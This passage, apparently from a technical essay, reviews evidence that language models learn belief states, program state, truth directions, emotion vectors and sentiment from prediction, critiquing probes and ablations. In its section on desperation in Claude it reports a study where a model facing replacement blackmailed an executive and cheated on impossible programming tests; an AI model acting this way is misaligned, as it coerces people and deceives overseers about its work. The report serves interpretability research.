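| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
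| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

In the second row, the 1 was either the fixed 1 or a random digit that happened to be 1. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, and a random digit follows it, so the probability that the next digit is random is 2/3.

After both "10" and "01", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it is 0, "100" can only be followed by 1, and "010" only by 0. So the difference between "10" and "01" doesn't help predict the next digit but can determine the one after it, as with John's attitude to parties at the comma.

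Shai and colleagues cite a theorem that a recurrent network can predict as well as possible only if its hidden state contains everything from the past that helps predict any part of the future. They say the implication for transformers is "much less obvious", and hypothesize that the same information must be somewhere in the layers at each position. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) overstates their claim by describing them as having shown that transformers with minimal loss "must internally represent" these probabilities.

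Their first experiment used Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. Its possible belief states form a fractal when plotted inside a triangle. A linear map from the network's 64-dimensional final residual stream reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted the map to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the map sent every point to the middle of the triangle, so the fitting method doesn't produce the fractal automatically.

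In Mess3, however, anyone who knows the next-token probabilities can calculate the belief state from them, so a network that represented only those probabilities would produce the same fractal. The more demanding test used a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many with identical next-token probabilities. The distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched the distances between the true belief states (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match). They matched the distances between next-token probabilities much less closely (0.31). The whole arrangement appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined all the layers.

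They also cite a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand. It predicts the same process perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, which shows that perfect prediction doesn't require a linear representation. Trained networks have one anyway, so the explanation must involve how training finds its solutions. Because Shai and colleagues didn't change any activations, their results show that belief states can be read from the activations, but not that the network uses them.

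*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state generally as any summary of the text so far that predicts the rest as well as the text itself does. For natural language, such a summary would need more numbers than a residual stream has, and sentiment alone would be far from enough. Suppose a text depends on ten independent yes-or-no facts, one of which is whether the writer is pleased. A joint belief about all 1,024 combinations takes 1,023 numbers, while separate beliefs about the ten facts take only ten. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues that transformers keep separate beliefs in this way. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the theory to several agents that exchange information, with each agent's beliefs forming a component of the whole system's belief state. On this view, a sentiment direction might be one small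 component of a much larger belief state.

### Belief states in large models

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in six open language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They gave each language model 20,000 letters generated by a hidden Markov model, without any explanation. They designed 30 of their 40 hidden Markov models for the study, so the language models had probably never seen text from those 30.

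The models' predictions improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters before levelling off. Linear probes could then read the belief state with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process.

Two of the new families of processes give better evidence of this than prediction accuracy does. In those families, the activations contained more information about the belief state than the true next-letter probabilities do. Accuracy wouldn't have shown this, because on a typical process Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as well as an ideal predictor that considers only the last four or so letters, and such a predictor needs no belief state.

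Balcells and colleagues then replaced the belief state at the last ten letters with a different one. Doing this in the last third of the layers moved the models' predictions towards those the new belief implies. The predictions were sometimes as accurate for the new belief as the unaltered model's had been for the old one. Inserting an unrelated belief had no such effect.

This is good causal evidence, but it doesn't establish exactly what the models use. The next-letter probabilities are part of every belief state, so they alone could have produced the change. Balcells and colleagues say it remains unresolved whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions. They also chose processes that the models predict well, so the study can show what accompanies good prediction, but not how often a model predicts well without it.

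### Where the robot is

A computer program has a hidden state too. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) trained a transformer with 350 million weights on 500,000 random programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. Each program had six to ten instructions, which could move the robot forward, turn it left or right, or make it put down or pick up a marker. Before each program, the text showed five starting grids and the grids that the program turns them into, but never the grids in between.

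The next instruction depends on where the robot is and what it still has to do, so tracking the robot helps the network predict the instruction. By the end of training, the network wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new tasks.

Jin and Rinard trained probes to detect which way the robot was facing, how far it was from its starting point and whether an obstacle was in front of it. A linear probe averaged 63.2% accuracy, and a small two-layer neural network reached 82.3%. During the second half of training, the probes' accuracy rose almost in step with the share of correct programs.

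The obvious worry is that the probe does the work. The activations might contain only the starting grids and a list of the instructions so far, and a powerful probe could learn to carry out those instructions itself. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the instructions mean, recalculated where the robot would be under the new meanings, and trained new probes on the original activations. A bare list of instructions should be just as useful for the new meanings as for the old. These are the accuracies:

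| Meaning of the instructions | Linear probe (%) | One-layer network (%) | Two-layer network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.2 | 79.1 | 82.3 |
| Left and right turns swapped | 57.3 | 76.7 | 80.6 |
| All five instructions reassigned | 53.1 | 66.7 | 76.1 |

Accuracy fell in every case, so Jin and Rinard reject the idea that the activations hold only a list.

The control has weaknesses, though. Swapping left and right produces a mirror image of the robot's path. A probe can compute much of the mirror image from the original, so we should expect only a small drop even if the network tracks the robot perfectly. Reassigning all five instructions gives a bigger drop, but it also makes the probe's task harder, because four of the five instructions now turn the robot, up from two.

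The prompt also includes the final grids, which show where the robot ends up under the original meanings. If the network only retained this information, the original states would be easier to read from its activations than the altered ones. The results are therefore evidence that the activations contain more than the instructions, but weaker evidence that the network follows the robot step by step.

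Jin and Rinard also suggest that the network represents where the robot will be after instructions the network hasn't written yet. Two instructions ahead, their strongest probe was 77.3% accurate, compared with 75.6% for assuming that the robot's state won't change. One instruction ahead, the probe did worse than this assumption (79.2% against 83.9%). The comparison slightly favors the assumption, which starts from perfect knowledge of the current state, but the evidence that the network represents future states is still weak.

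The control changes what the probe has to read but not the network, so it provides no causal evidence that the network uses the robot's state. The experiments that edit a network's representation of an Othello board provide evidence closer to what this question needs.

### True and false company

Many researchers have found directions in language models that separate true statements from false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that prediction produces such a direction because true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. For example, a page that claims the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most pages to add that the Earth is flat. A model that recognises the first claim as false can therefore predict the second one better.

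The evidence comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators labelled each event. About 2.1% of the events were labelled "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both have this label 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09%.

This is weak support, because the annotators labeled an event "certain-false" when the article presented it as not having happened. The count therefore shows that denials cluster together, and an article full of denials may be entirely accurate. The incentive would also be tiny, since at these frequencies the label of one event provides only about 0.0003 bits of information about the label of another. The incentive could be larger in text with more misinformation.

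Their artificial text offers a much larger one. Each example contains two pairs of a subject and an attribute, such as France and Paris, then Churchill and British. Either both attributes are correct or both are random, so the first pair shows whether to expect a correct attribute in the second. If *ρ* is the share of correct examples and there are very many possible attributes, a network that recognises which kind of example it is reading can save

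H(*ρ*) = −*ρ* log₂ *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log₂ (1 − *ρ*) bits

on the second attribute. This is 1 bit when half the examples are correct and 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on text that was 99% correct. Within about 1,000 batches, it memorised the correct attributes, and then predicted them even in examples that began with a wrong one. After around 7,500 batches, a linear probe could suddenly distinguish correct examples from random ones. At about the same time, the network's confidence in the correct second attribute fell when the first was wrong.

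The network does this partly by cancellation. It learns roughly opposite vectors for a subject and its correct attribute, so "France" and "Paris" nearly cancel when attention averages them, while "France" and "Rome" leave a remainder. The network then rescales the total to a standard length, say 1. If the part of the vector pointing to the next answer has length 1 and there is no remainder, rescaling leaves it unchanged. A perpendicular remainder of length 3 makes the total length √10, so rescaling shrinks the useful part to about 0.32 and the prediction becomes less confident. Rescaling also makes the correct and incorrect examples linearly separable. Before it, a linear probe did no better than chance.

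The same sequence appeared when they trained ordinary small transformers on pairs of English sentences that were either both true or both false. They then tested Llama 3 8B, which nobody had trained on such pairs. After two false sentences, the model gave the correct ending of the next sentence a probability 4.55 times lower than after two true ones. Adding the difference between its average activations for true and false sentences raised the probability of the correct ending, even after false sentences.

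So Llama's predictions respond to this direction, but Ravfogel and colleagues didn't remove it to test how much the model normally relies on it. They describe their mechanism as one possible way for a truth direction to form, and probably not the only one. Their networks also learn a limited kind of truth. The "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with the subject in training, so a popular myth could count as true.

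### Desperation in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They explain that representing emotions would help a model predict text. For example, a frustrated customer phrases a reply differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character in a story makes different choices from a calm one.

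To find the model's emotion directions, they listed 171 emotion words and, for each one, had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. They recorded the residual stream from the 50th token of each story onwards, averaged it over all the stories for an emotion, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral text, since that variation might have nothing to do with emotion.

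The resulting vectors track more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. Changing the dose from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, with every other word unchanged, raised the "terrified" vector's activation in the later layers, even though the user sounds happy.

The vectors also track the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming phrase, which is more temporary than a character's mood. Sofroniew and colleagues trained another probe to find a lasting emotional state, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. The model may instead attend to earlier tokens when a character's mood becomes relevant, as a transformer can do with a review's sentiment.

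To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues used a scenario in which the model plays a company's AI assistant. It learns from emails that the company will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. These are the rates when they added or subtracted a vector with 5% of the residual stream's average length:

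| Vector | Added (%) | Subtracted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 72 | 0 |
| Calm | 0 | 66 |

The vectors also affected how often the model cheated on programming tasks with impossible tests. It cheated in about 5% of runs when the researchers subtracted twice as much of the "desperate" vector, and in about 70% when they added it.

The increases show only that the model's behavior is sensitive to the desperation feature. The drop from 22% to 0% suggests that desperation had contributed to the blackmail in the unaltered model, although subtracting a fixed amount of the feature isn't the same as removing it. Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the model isn't simply responding to how pleasant the emotion is. Sofroniew and colleagues say that their results don't imply that the model feels anything.

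### Did prediction produce the emotion vectors?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had much more training after it learned to predict text, so Sofroniew and colleagues compared it with the base model, the version from before that training. They measured both with the same vectors just before the assistant's reply. The two models' activation patterns had a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones. The later training made the assistant more "brooding" and "gloomy" and less "playful" and "exuberant".

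The researchers conclude that the model probably inherited most of its emotion representations from next-token prediction. The correlations support this, as does their finding that the vectors work much the same way for fictional characters, users and the assistant. But they extracted the vectors from the finished model and assumed that these meant the same thing in the base model, without testing whether the vectors themselves had changed. The blackmail experiments also don't show how the base model uses them.

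Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, looked for the components that produce an emotion in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. They gave the model descriptions of everyday events and told it to reply with one of six emotions, such as anger or fear. They found a direction for each emotion in every layer, then ranked the MLP neurons by how much each contributes to that direction.

Setting the top two to four neurons in each layer to zero sharply reduced the emotion's score, which is the total value along its directions. Zeroing up to 128 neurons per layer reduced it only a little further, and zeroing random neurons barely changed it. About a hundred neurons in the whole model therefore have an outsized influence on the score. Part of this result is guaranteed, because Wang and colleagues chose the neurons that contribute most to the score. They also didn't test whether the model's replies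 became less emotional.

They did examine the replies in the opposite experiment, where they removed the instruction to sound emotional and added an emotion's typical activity to selected neurons and attention heads. Another language model classified 99.65% of the replies as expressing the intended emotion. Changing these components is therefore enough to make the model express an emotion, although it might normally do so in other ways.

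Instruction training may have strengthened these circuits, as it may have in the sentiment experiments on Llama and Qwen models. It may also have suppressed others. When Wang and colleagues added emotion directions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its output expressed happiness and surprise more than 92% of the time, but anger, sadness, fear and disgust less than 5% of the time. They suspect safety training caused the difference.

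### What follows from a sentence

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "My sister bought a spaniel" entails "My sister bought a dog." *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proves that a perfect language model's predictions would be enough to determine whether one sentence entails another, provided that writers are truthful and avoid telling readers what they already know.

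The sentence about the dog adds nothing after the sentence about the spaniel, just as it would add nothing after itself. Writers who avoid redundancy should therefore be equally unlikely to write it in either place. If the first sentence had left open whether she bought a dog, the second would add information, so writers would be more likely to include it. Comparing the second sentence's probability after the first with its probability after itself therefore shows whether the first entails the second.

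Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried a similar test on real models in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* The models' probabilities distinguished entailed sentences from non-entailed ones well above chance, though not perfectly. Contrary to the theory, entailed sentences were more likely to come next, apparently because people often restate things when they explain or draw conclusions.

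The models had learned how people actually write, and the theory's assumption about writers was wrong. The test uses only the models' outputs, so it doesn't locate entailment inside a model or provide causal evidence. A model might also reach some of the right answers just because "spaniel" makes "dog" more likely.

### Can form alone teach meaning?

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker uses them to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. Text contains only the words. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands and learns to imitate their messages. When one person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't work out useful advice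 because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

Jin and Rinard answer with their Karel experiment. They point out that Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn what programs mean from examples of inputs and outputs, but only if its developer has equipped it to interpret those examples. The Karel network wasn't equipped to do this, yet it learned something about the robot's state just by predicting the next token. Jin and Rinard also acknowledge that Merrill and colleagues proved in 2021 that, under strong assumptions that don't hold for Karel, the meaning of some programs can't be learned from text.

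The reply works for Karel because everything a Karel program is about, the grid and what is on it, also appears in the text. Most language is about things that don't appear in the text. The entailment result partly extends the reply to ordinary language, because whether one sentence entails another can be inferred from text without observing what the sentences describe.

Suppose we replace each word in a training corpus with its own arbitrary code. A network trained on the codes could reach the same loss with the same internal features. One of its directions would still track whether a reviewer is pleased, in the sense that it would predict which codes come later. But nothing in the corpus would connect any code to a film, a robot or a person, so by Bender and Koller's definition the network wouldn't understand the reviews, however well it predicted them.

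Their argument is therefore compatible with all the probe and intervention results, and with the claim that prediction rewards tracking hidden variables. It conflicts with Hinton's claim that prediction forces a model to understand, if he means understanding in their sense.

### What the text has to be like

Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments show most directly how a feature depends on the training text. Their networks still learned to separate true from false when 99.9% of the examples were correct, although it took longer, but the fully trained networks did not when every example was correct. In that case the first attribute no longer helped predict the second, and the networks soon stopped attending to it. Likewise, representing sentiment should not help a network predict text from a corpus of only favourable reviews, however many opinion words they contain.

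The exception was a simplified version of the network with fixed attention, which developed a truth direction even when every example was correct. Variation in the text makes a feature useful for prediction, but training can sometimes produce the feature without that variation.

Even if a semantic feature varies across the training text, a model may not learn it when something simpler predicts the text equally well. Ravfogel and colleagues removed every stylistic difference between true and false examples from their artificial text, so the network could use only the facts it had memorised. Real misinformation may have a recognisable style, and a model could rely on that style instead of the facts. The Karel programs offer fewer such shortcuts, because the same instruction can be right or wrong depending on where the robot is.

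The text also determines what the model learns, which may be narrower than the researcher's name for it suggests. A "truth" direction may represent what people usually say, and an "emotion" vector may represent the feeling that matters for the next phrase. For entailment, the models' probabilities reflected people's habit of repeating themselves, contrary to the theory's assumption that people don't do this.

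## What results would confirm or undermine the claim?

A network that predicts new reviews equally well without tracking sentiment would refute the necessity claim. The incentive claim would still hold as long as training usually produces networks that track sentiment, and does so because tracking it lowers the loss. A researcher who finds a sentiment direction in a trained model therefore still has to show that training produced it, that the model uses it to make predictions, and that it depends on the training text as the argument implies.

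### Comparing with a network that learned nothing

A network with random weights still turns different words into different activations, so a classifier can often predict sentiment from those activations. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) measured how well this works. They combined the pretrained word vectors of each sentence using networks with random weights, and trained only a logistic regression on the result.

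Their best random network was an echo state network, a recurrent network whose random weights are fixed and scaled so that the influence of earlier words gradually fades. It read each sentence in both directions, and they kept each unit's highest value.

They used five of the datasets on which Radford and colleagues tested the 2017 network. These are the accuracies, alongside those of a linear classifier that counts words and short phrases, and of skip-thought, the encoder that earlier researchers had trained on books:

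| Dataset | Word counts (%) | Random network (%) | Skip-thought (%) | 2017 network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes sentences | 79.4 | 78.1 | 79.4 | 86.9 |
| Customer reviews | 81.8 | 80.0 | 83.1 | 91.4 |
| Treebank | – | 83.0 | 82.9 | 91.8 |
| Opinion polarity | 86.3 | 88.5 | 89.3 | 88.5 |
| Subjective or objective | 93.2 | 92.6 | 93.7 | 94.6 |

The 2017 network, trained for a month on Amazon reviews, beats the one with random weights and good word vectors by about 9 points on both collections of film-review sentences. On opinion polarity the two score about the same, so the training didn't help there. The incentive claim predicts roughly this pattern, with large gains on text that resembles the training corpus and small ones elsewhere.

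The comparison probably understates what training added. The random network started from word vectors that already contained a good deal of information about words, while the 2017 network had to learn everything from bytes. A better baseline would be the 2017 network with its initial random weights. The lowest score that Puri and colleagues reported for a trained network on the treebank was 65.4%, so an untrained one would probably score lower.

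The baseline also needs the same number of units as the network under test. When Wieting and Kiela pooled the 300-number word vectors directly, they got 80.0% on the treebank. Expanding the vectors to 4,096 numbers with a random matrix raised this to 81.8%, although the matrix adds no information about sentiment. Classes that overlap in a small space are often easier for a linear classifier to separate in a large one.

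Skip-thought is some evidence against the view that predicting any kind of text is enough to learn sentiment. It learned by predicting the sentences before and after each sentence in a book, and on the sentiment treebank it did no better than a network with random weights. Wieting and Kiela say the comparison isn't entirely fair, because skip-thought used older word vectors.

Word-count classifiers come within half a point of the sentiment neuron on IMDB and beat the whole network on Yelp. This is weaker evidence against the claim than it looks, because these classifiers learn which words are favourable from labelled examples. Eleven labelled sentences contain perhaps 200 words, so a classifier trained on them cannot use the word "shoddy" unless it happens to appear there. The 2017 network's good performance with 11 labels is therefore better evidence of what it learned from prediction than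 its accuracy with thousands of labels.

### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe can also learn a property from its own training labels. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained probes to predict it. The language model can't have learned these made-up labels, so a probe's accuracy on them shows how well it can memorise words. They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones its selectivity.

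These are their results for the first layer of ELMo, an older recurrent language model:

| Probe | Real parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally informative from the first column alone. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to recognise which word is present.

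Other researchers dispute what the control shows. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best model for the control task just memorises, because each word gets one fixed label, whereas a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% accuracy on random labels. Hewitt and Liang's measure ranked it the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other evidence suggested the opposite. High accuracy on random labels can reflect how clearly the activations identify each word, rather than a fault in the probe.

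To adapt the control to sentiment, a researcher could give each opinion word a random sign, so that "superb" and "dreary" might both count as positive, and label each review by the majority of its signs. Randomly labelling whole reviews would be useless, because no probe could predict the labels of new reviews. A probe that did as well on the word-based labels as on real sentiment would probably be relying on a memorised word list.

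Classifying reviews by a cut-off on the single sentiment neuron leaves almost no room for memorising, because the researcher chooses only one of 4,096 units and the value of the cut-off. If none of the units were related to sentiment, the best of them would classify only about 51% of IMDB's 25,000 test reviews correctly by luck, whereas the sentiment neuron classified 92.30% correctly.

### The missing measurement in bits

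If the feature passes both checks, the next step is to remove it from the running model and measure how many more bits the model needs to encode ordinary reviews. This is the most direct test of whether a trained model uses the feature to make predictions, and apparently nobody has published the result for sentiment.

In the review with ten opinion words, a model that can no longer carry tone forward predicts the first opinion word as well as before, because there is no earlier evidence of tone to use. Its loss rises by 0.32 bits on the second and by up to 0.53 bits on later ones, for a total of 4.3 bits. General damage to the model would raise the loss as much on the first opinion word as on the tenth, and would also raise it on neutral words such as "the" and "delivery".

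This pattern matters more than the total increase, because an ablation can easily cause an increase that small by accident. An average Amazon review has about 463 bytes, or about 115 tokens at four bytes each, so an extra 4.3 bits per review would raise perplexity by only about 2.6%.

*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports an accident of this kind. In 19 models, the study removed a direction connected with answering yes or no. Perplexity rose, but most of the rise came from the change at the first token of the text, which many attention heads attend to by default. When the researchers left that token alone, perplexity rose by at most 1.3% in 18 of the models and by 10% in Gemma 2 27B. Even in models where the original rise was small, leaving the first token alone reduced the increase by as much as 8 percentage points, about three times the whole effect we'd expect from sentiment.

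A random direction would be a poor control here, as it was in Khan and colleagues' experiments, where ordinary text in Gemma 2 27B varied about 63 times as much along the yes-or-no direction as along an average one. A fair control for sentiment would be a direction unrelated to opinion along which reviews vary as much as they do along the sentiment direction.

### A test that exists for grammar

The most similar measurement concerns parts of speech. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method for removing everything a linear classifier could use to identify a property. It relies on a theorem that if the average activation is the same for every class, a linear classifier can do no better than guess from the class frequencies. In the invented network where sentiment is A + B, favourable reviews average (1, 1) and unfavourable ones average (−1, −1). Removing the sum moves both averages to (0, 0).

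Many edits would make the averages equal, and LEACE picks the one that changes the activations least. The researchers applied it to the input of each layer in turn, recalculating it each time because an edit in one layer changes what the next layer receives. Then they measured loss on samples of the kind of text the models had trained on, in bits per byte:

| Model | Intact | Random directions removed | Part of speech removed (LEACE) | Part of speech removed (SAL) | Token frequencies only |
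|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |

These models clearly depend on grammatical information, since removing random directions instead barely affected their predictions. But the size of the effect is hard to interpret. With the grammatical information removed, Pythia-12B predicted worse than a model that uses only token frequencies. The loss of part-of-speech information can't fully explain this, because an ideal predictor without it could still use those frequencies. The later layers must also have received activations unlike any in training. SAL, an older removal method, worsened predictions even more, which the researchers attribute to its harming other useful features.

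The extra bits therefore measure how much worse this particular model predicts without the feature, rather than how many bits the information would save a model trained without it. For sentiment, a rise of 0.009 bits per byte on later opinion words would fit the incentive claim well. A rise of 2 bits on every word would mainly show that removing the feature had damaged the model in other ways.

### Readable but hardly used

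The opposite outcome is also possible, and researchers have seen something close to it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed five grammatical properties and named entities from BERT, a transformer that predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. They trained a linear classifier to detect the property, removed the directions it used, and trained another, until no classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the commonest label. Then they checked how often BERT still predicted the hidden word:

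| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Always guessing the commonest label (%) | Hidden words correct, intact (%) | Random directions removed (%) | Property removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 84.4 | 31.8 | 57.0 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Named entities | 90.7 | 86.1 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 59.3 | 57.7 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 58.5 | 57.7 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

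A probe detected the starts of phrases in BERT's representations about as accurately as parts of speech, but removing the information about phrase starts barely affected BERT's predictions. A similar result for sentiment would undermine the incentive claim, at least for the model tested, because the model would represent sentiment even though this barely improved its predictions.

The experiment has to use the task the model was trained on. When Elazar and colleagues let BERT see the word it had to output, removing the phrase boundaries raised accuracy slightly, from 94.0% to 94.2% and 94.3%. The small drops in accuracy in the table appeared only when they hid the word. Most sentiment experiments ask a model for a verdict on a review, which is also a different task from continuing the review.

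Their method can also remove too much. To erase the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, it took out 820 directions from vectors of only 768 numbers, which left nothing. Removing random directions instead did the same damage. *LEACE* reports that repeating the classifier step 20 times for parts of speech deleted 360 dimensions without completely erasing the property, whereas its newer method needed to delete only 17. The older method had its largest effect in layer 6 and the newer one in layer 11, so the conclusion about where BERT uses parts of speech depended on the removal method.

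Elazar and colleagues checked whether removing a property from a model had also removed other information. They gave the property's true value back to the model, retrained the last step, and tested whether performance recovered. For sentiment, we would supply the review's rating. If the removal took out only sentiment, the loss should return to about its original level or slightly below, because a true label can lower the loss by up to one more bit.

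### Damage that spreads, and damage that heals

Features can share components. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) ablated neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B that contribute to gender stereotypes, such as expecting "she" after "nurse". This also damaged the models' knowledge that "she" goes with "woman". A sentiment direction might similarly carry information about how informal a reviewer is, or whether the review is about to end.

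After removing a feature from a model, researchers can test the model on something that doesn't need the feature. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) removed syntax from translation models and tested them on translating isolated content words, which requires no syntax. Accuracy fell only slightly. Similarly, removing sentiment should hardly change a model's loss on train timetables and recipes.

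Removing a feature's direction may also remove too little of the feature. *Centered Ablation* (2026) describes removing directions for emotions such as sadness and fear while three models wrote short stories. The stories contained 17% fewer emotion words on average, but the share judged to express the emotion fell by only 2.9 percentage points. Either the models also represented the emotion elsewhere, or the plot conveyed it without the usual vocabulary. Prediction loss would be more sensitive than a judgment of the whole story, because a model that expects fewer sad words in a sad story has a higher loss on each one that appears.

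Self-repair makes an ablation understate how much the removed component contributes. Suppose one attention head adds 2 to the logit difference between "great" and "awful", and a second head adds nothing while the first is working but adds 1.5 when the first is missing. Removing the first head lowers the difference only from 2 to 1.5. If we also hold the second head's output at its original value, the difference falls to zero.

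The fall to zero measures what the first head normally contributes, while the fall to 1.5 measures how much worse the whole model does. Removing the feature at every layer, as *LEACE* does, makes one kind of repair harder, because a later layer can't simply recompute sentiment from the earlier words and pass it on.

Patching has the opposite problem, since it can make a feature look more important than it is. Tigges and colleagues cite Lange, Makelov and Nanda (2023) on this "interpretability illusion". The direction P + Q from the earlier example produces such an illusion.

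Patching the two parts separately exposes this illusion. Patching P alone changes nothing, because the later layers don't use it. Patching Q alone also changes nothing, because Q is 0 in both reviews. Only patching the mixture has an effect. In a real model, a researcher could divide a sentiment direction into the part that the later weights use and the part they don't. If patching only the part they use has no effect, the original result was an illusion.

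### Reviews in which tone predicts nothing

All these experiments start with a trained model. To show that a model learned a sentiment feature because sentiment helps predict the next token, a researcher has to vary how much sentiment helps and train new models. The position paper *Let's Develop Data Probes to Fundamentally Understand How Data Affects LLM Performance* (2026) recommends a general version of this approach, in which researchers generate text by a process whose statistics they can vary and measure, then train models on it.

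For sentiment, we could vary how consistent reviewers are. In the toy review, 90% of a pleased reviewer's opinion words are "great". If we lower this figure and make the same change for displeased reviewers, each word still appears equally often in the corpus as a whole, but earlier opinion words reveal less and less about later ones:

| Opinion words that match the reviewer's attitude (%) | Bits saved by tracking sentiment over ten slots |
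|---|---|
| 90 | 4.31 |
| 80 | 1.85 |
| 70 | 0.51 |
| 60 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 0 |

The reduction in loss from tracking the balance of "great" and "awful" is about a hundred times smaller at 60% than at 90%. If the incentive claim is right, the feature should weaken as that reduction shrinks, and small networks should be the first to stop learning it because they have less capacity. If networks trained at 50% tracked the balance as well as networks trained at 90%, something other than lower loss would have to explain the feature.

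A researcher could apply the same idea to real reviews by swapping sentences at random among reviews of the same product, regardless of rating. Vocabulary, grammar and subject would stay much the same, but the tone of one sentence would do little to predict the tone of the next, except by indicating whether the product is any good. A network trained on this text should track tone within a sentence but not carry it over to the next.

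A separate experiment could keep reviewers consistent and vary the number of opinion words per review. Tracking sentiment doesn't improve prediction when a review has only one opinion word, but it helps more with each additional one. The researcher should keep the total number of opinion words in the corpus fixed by spreading them over more or fewer reviews. Otherwise, a weak sentiment feature might only mean that the network had too few chances to learn the words.

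These experiments test the incentive claim's explanation of why the feature appears. They don't test the necessity claim, which covers only text where sentiment helps prediction. The closest existing result comes from Ravfogel and colleagues, whose networks, except for one simplified version, learned to separate true from false only when some examples were wrong. Another check, which would take little compute today, would be to train a network on novels and test it on reviews, which Radford and colleagues didn't do.

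### Watching the feature form

If lower loss drives a network to learn sentiment, the two should appear together during training. EleutherAI published copies of its Pythia models from many points in their training, so a researcher could make three measurements on each copy:

- how accurately a simple probe reads sentiment just before opinion words
- how much the loss on an opinion word rises when the researcher replaces the earlier opinion words with neutral ones
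- how much the loss on opinion words rises when the researcher removes the sentiment direction

The second measurement doesn't require access to the model's activations, and it shows when the model's predictions begin to depend on tone, by whatever mechanism. If the incentive claim is right, all three measurements should start rising at around the same time. If the second rose long before the other two, the model would be predicting opinion words from tone without using the sentiment direction, perhaps through separate word associations. If the probe succeeded long before the other two rose, the feature would have arisen for some other reason and the model would have started using it later.

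The existing evidence is suggestive at best. NVIDIA's team saw its sentiment neuron emerge early in training, and in the table by Puri and colleagues, sentiment was easier to read from the networks with lower loss. But nearly everything a language model does improves during training, so the fact that prediction and the sentiment feature improve together is weak evidence of a connection. A better test would measure the loss on opinion words separately and repeat the training with several random starts. If the feature appeared at different times in different runs, and the loss on opinion words fell at those same times, the match would be unlikely to be a coincidence.

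### A model that predicts as well without sentiment

A model that had equally low loss on new reviews, but from which nobody could recover sentiment, would refute the necessity claim. If "equally low" refers to the average loss, such a model is probably easy to build. The 2017 network reached 1.12 bits per byte, and the larger network of Puri and colleagues reached 1.038 on the same kind of text. By the rough estimate above, tracking sentiment lowers the loss by only about 0.009 bits per byte, so a larger network could predict better than the 2017 network without tracking sentiment at all.

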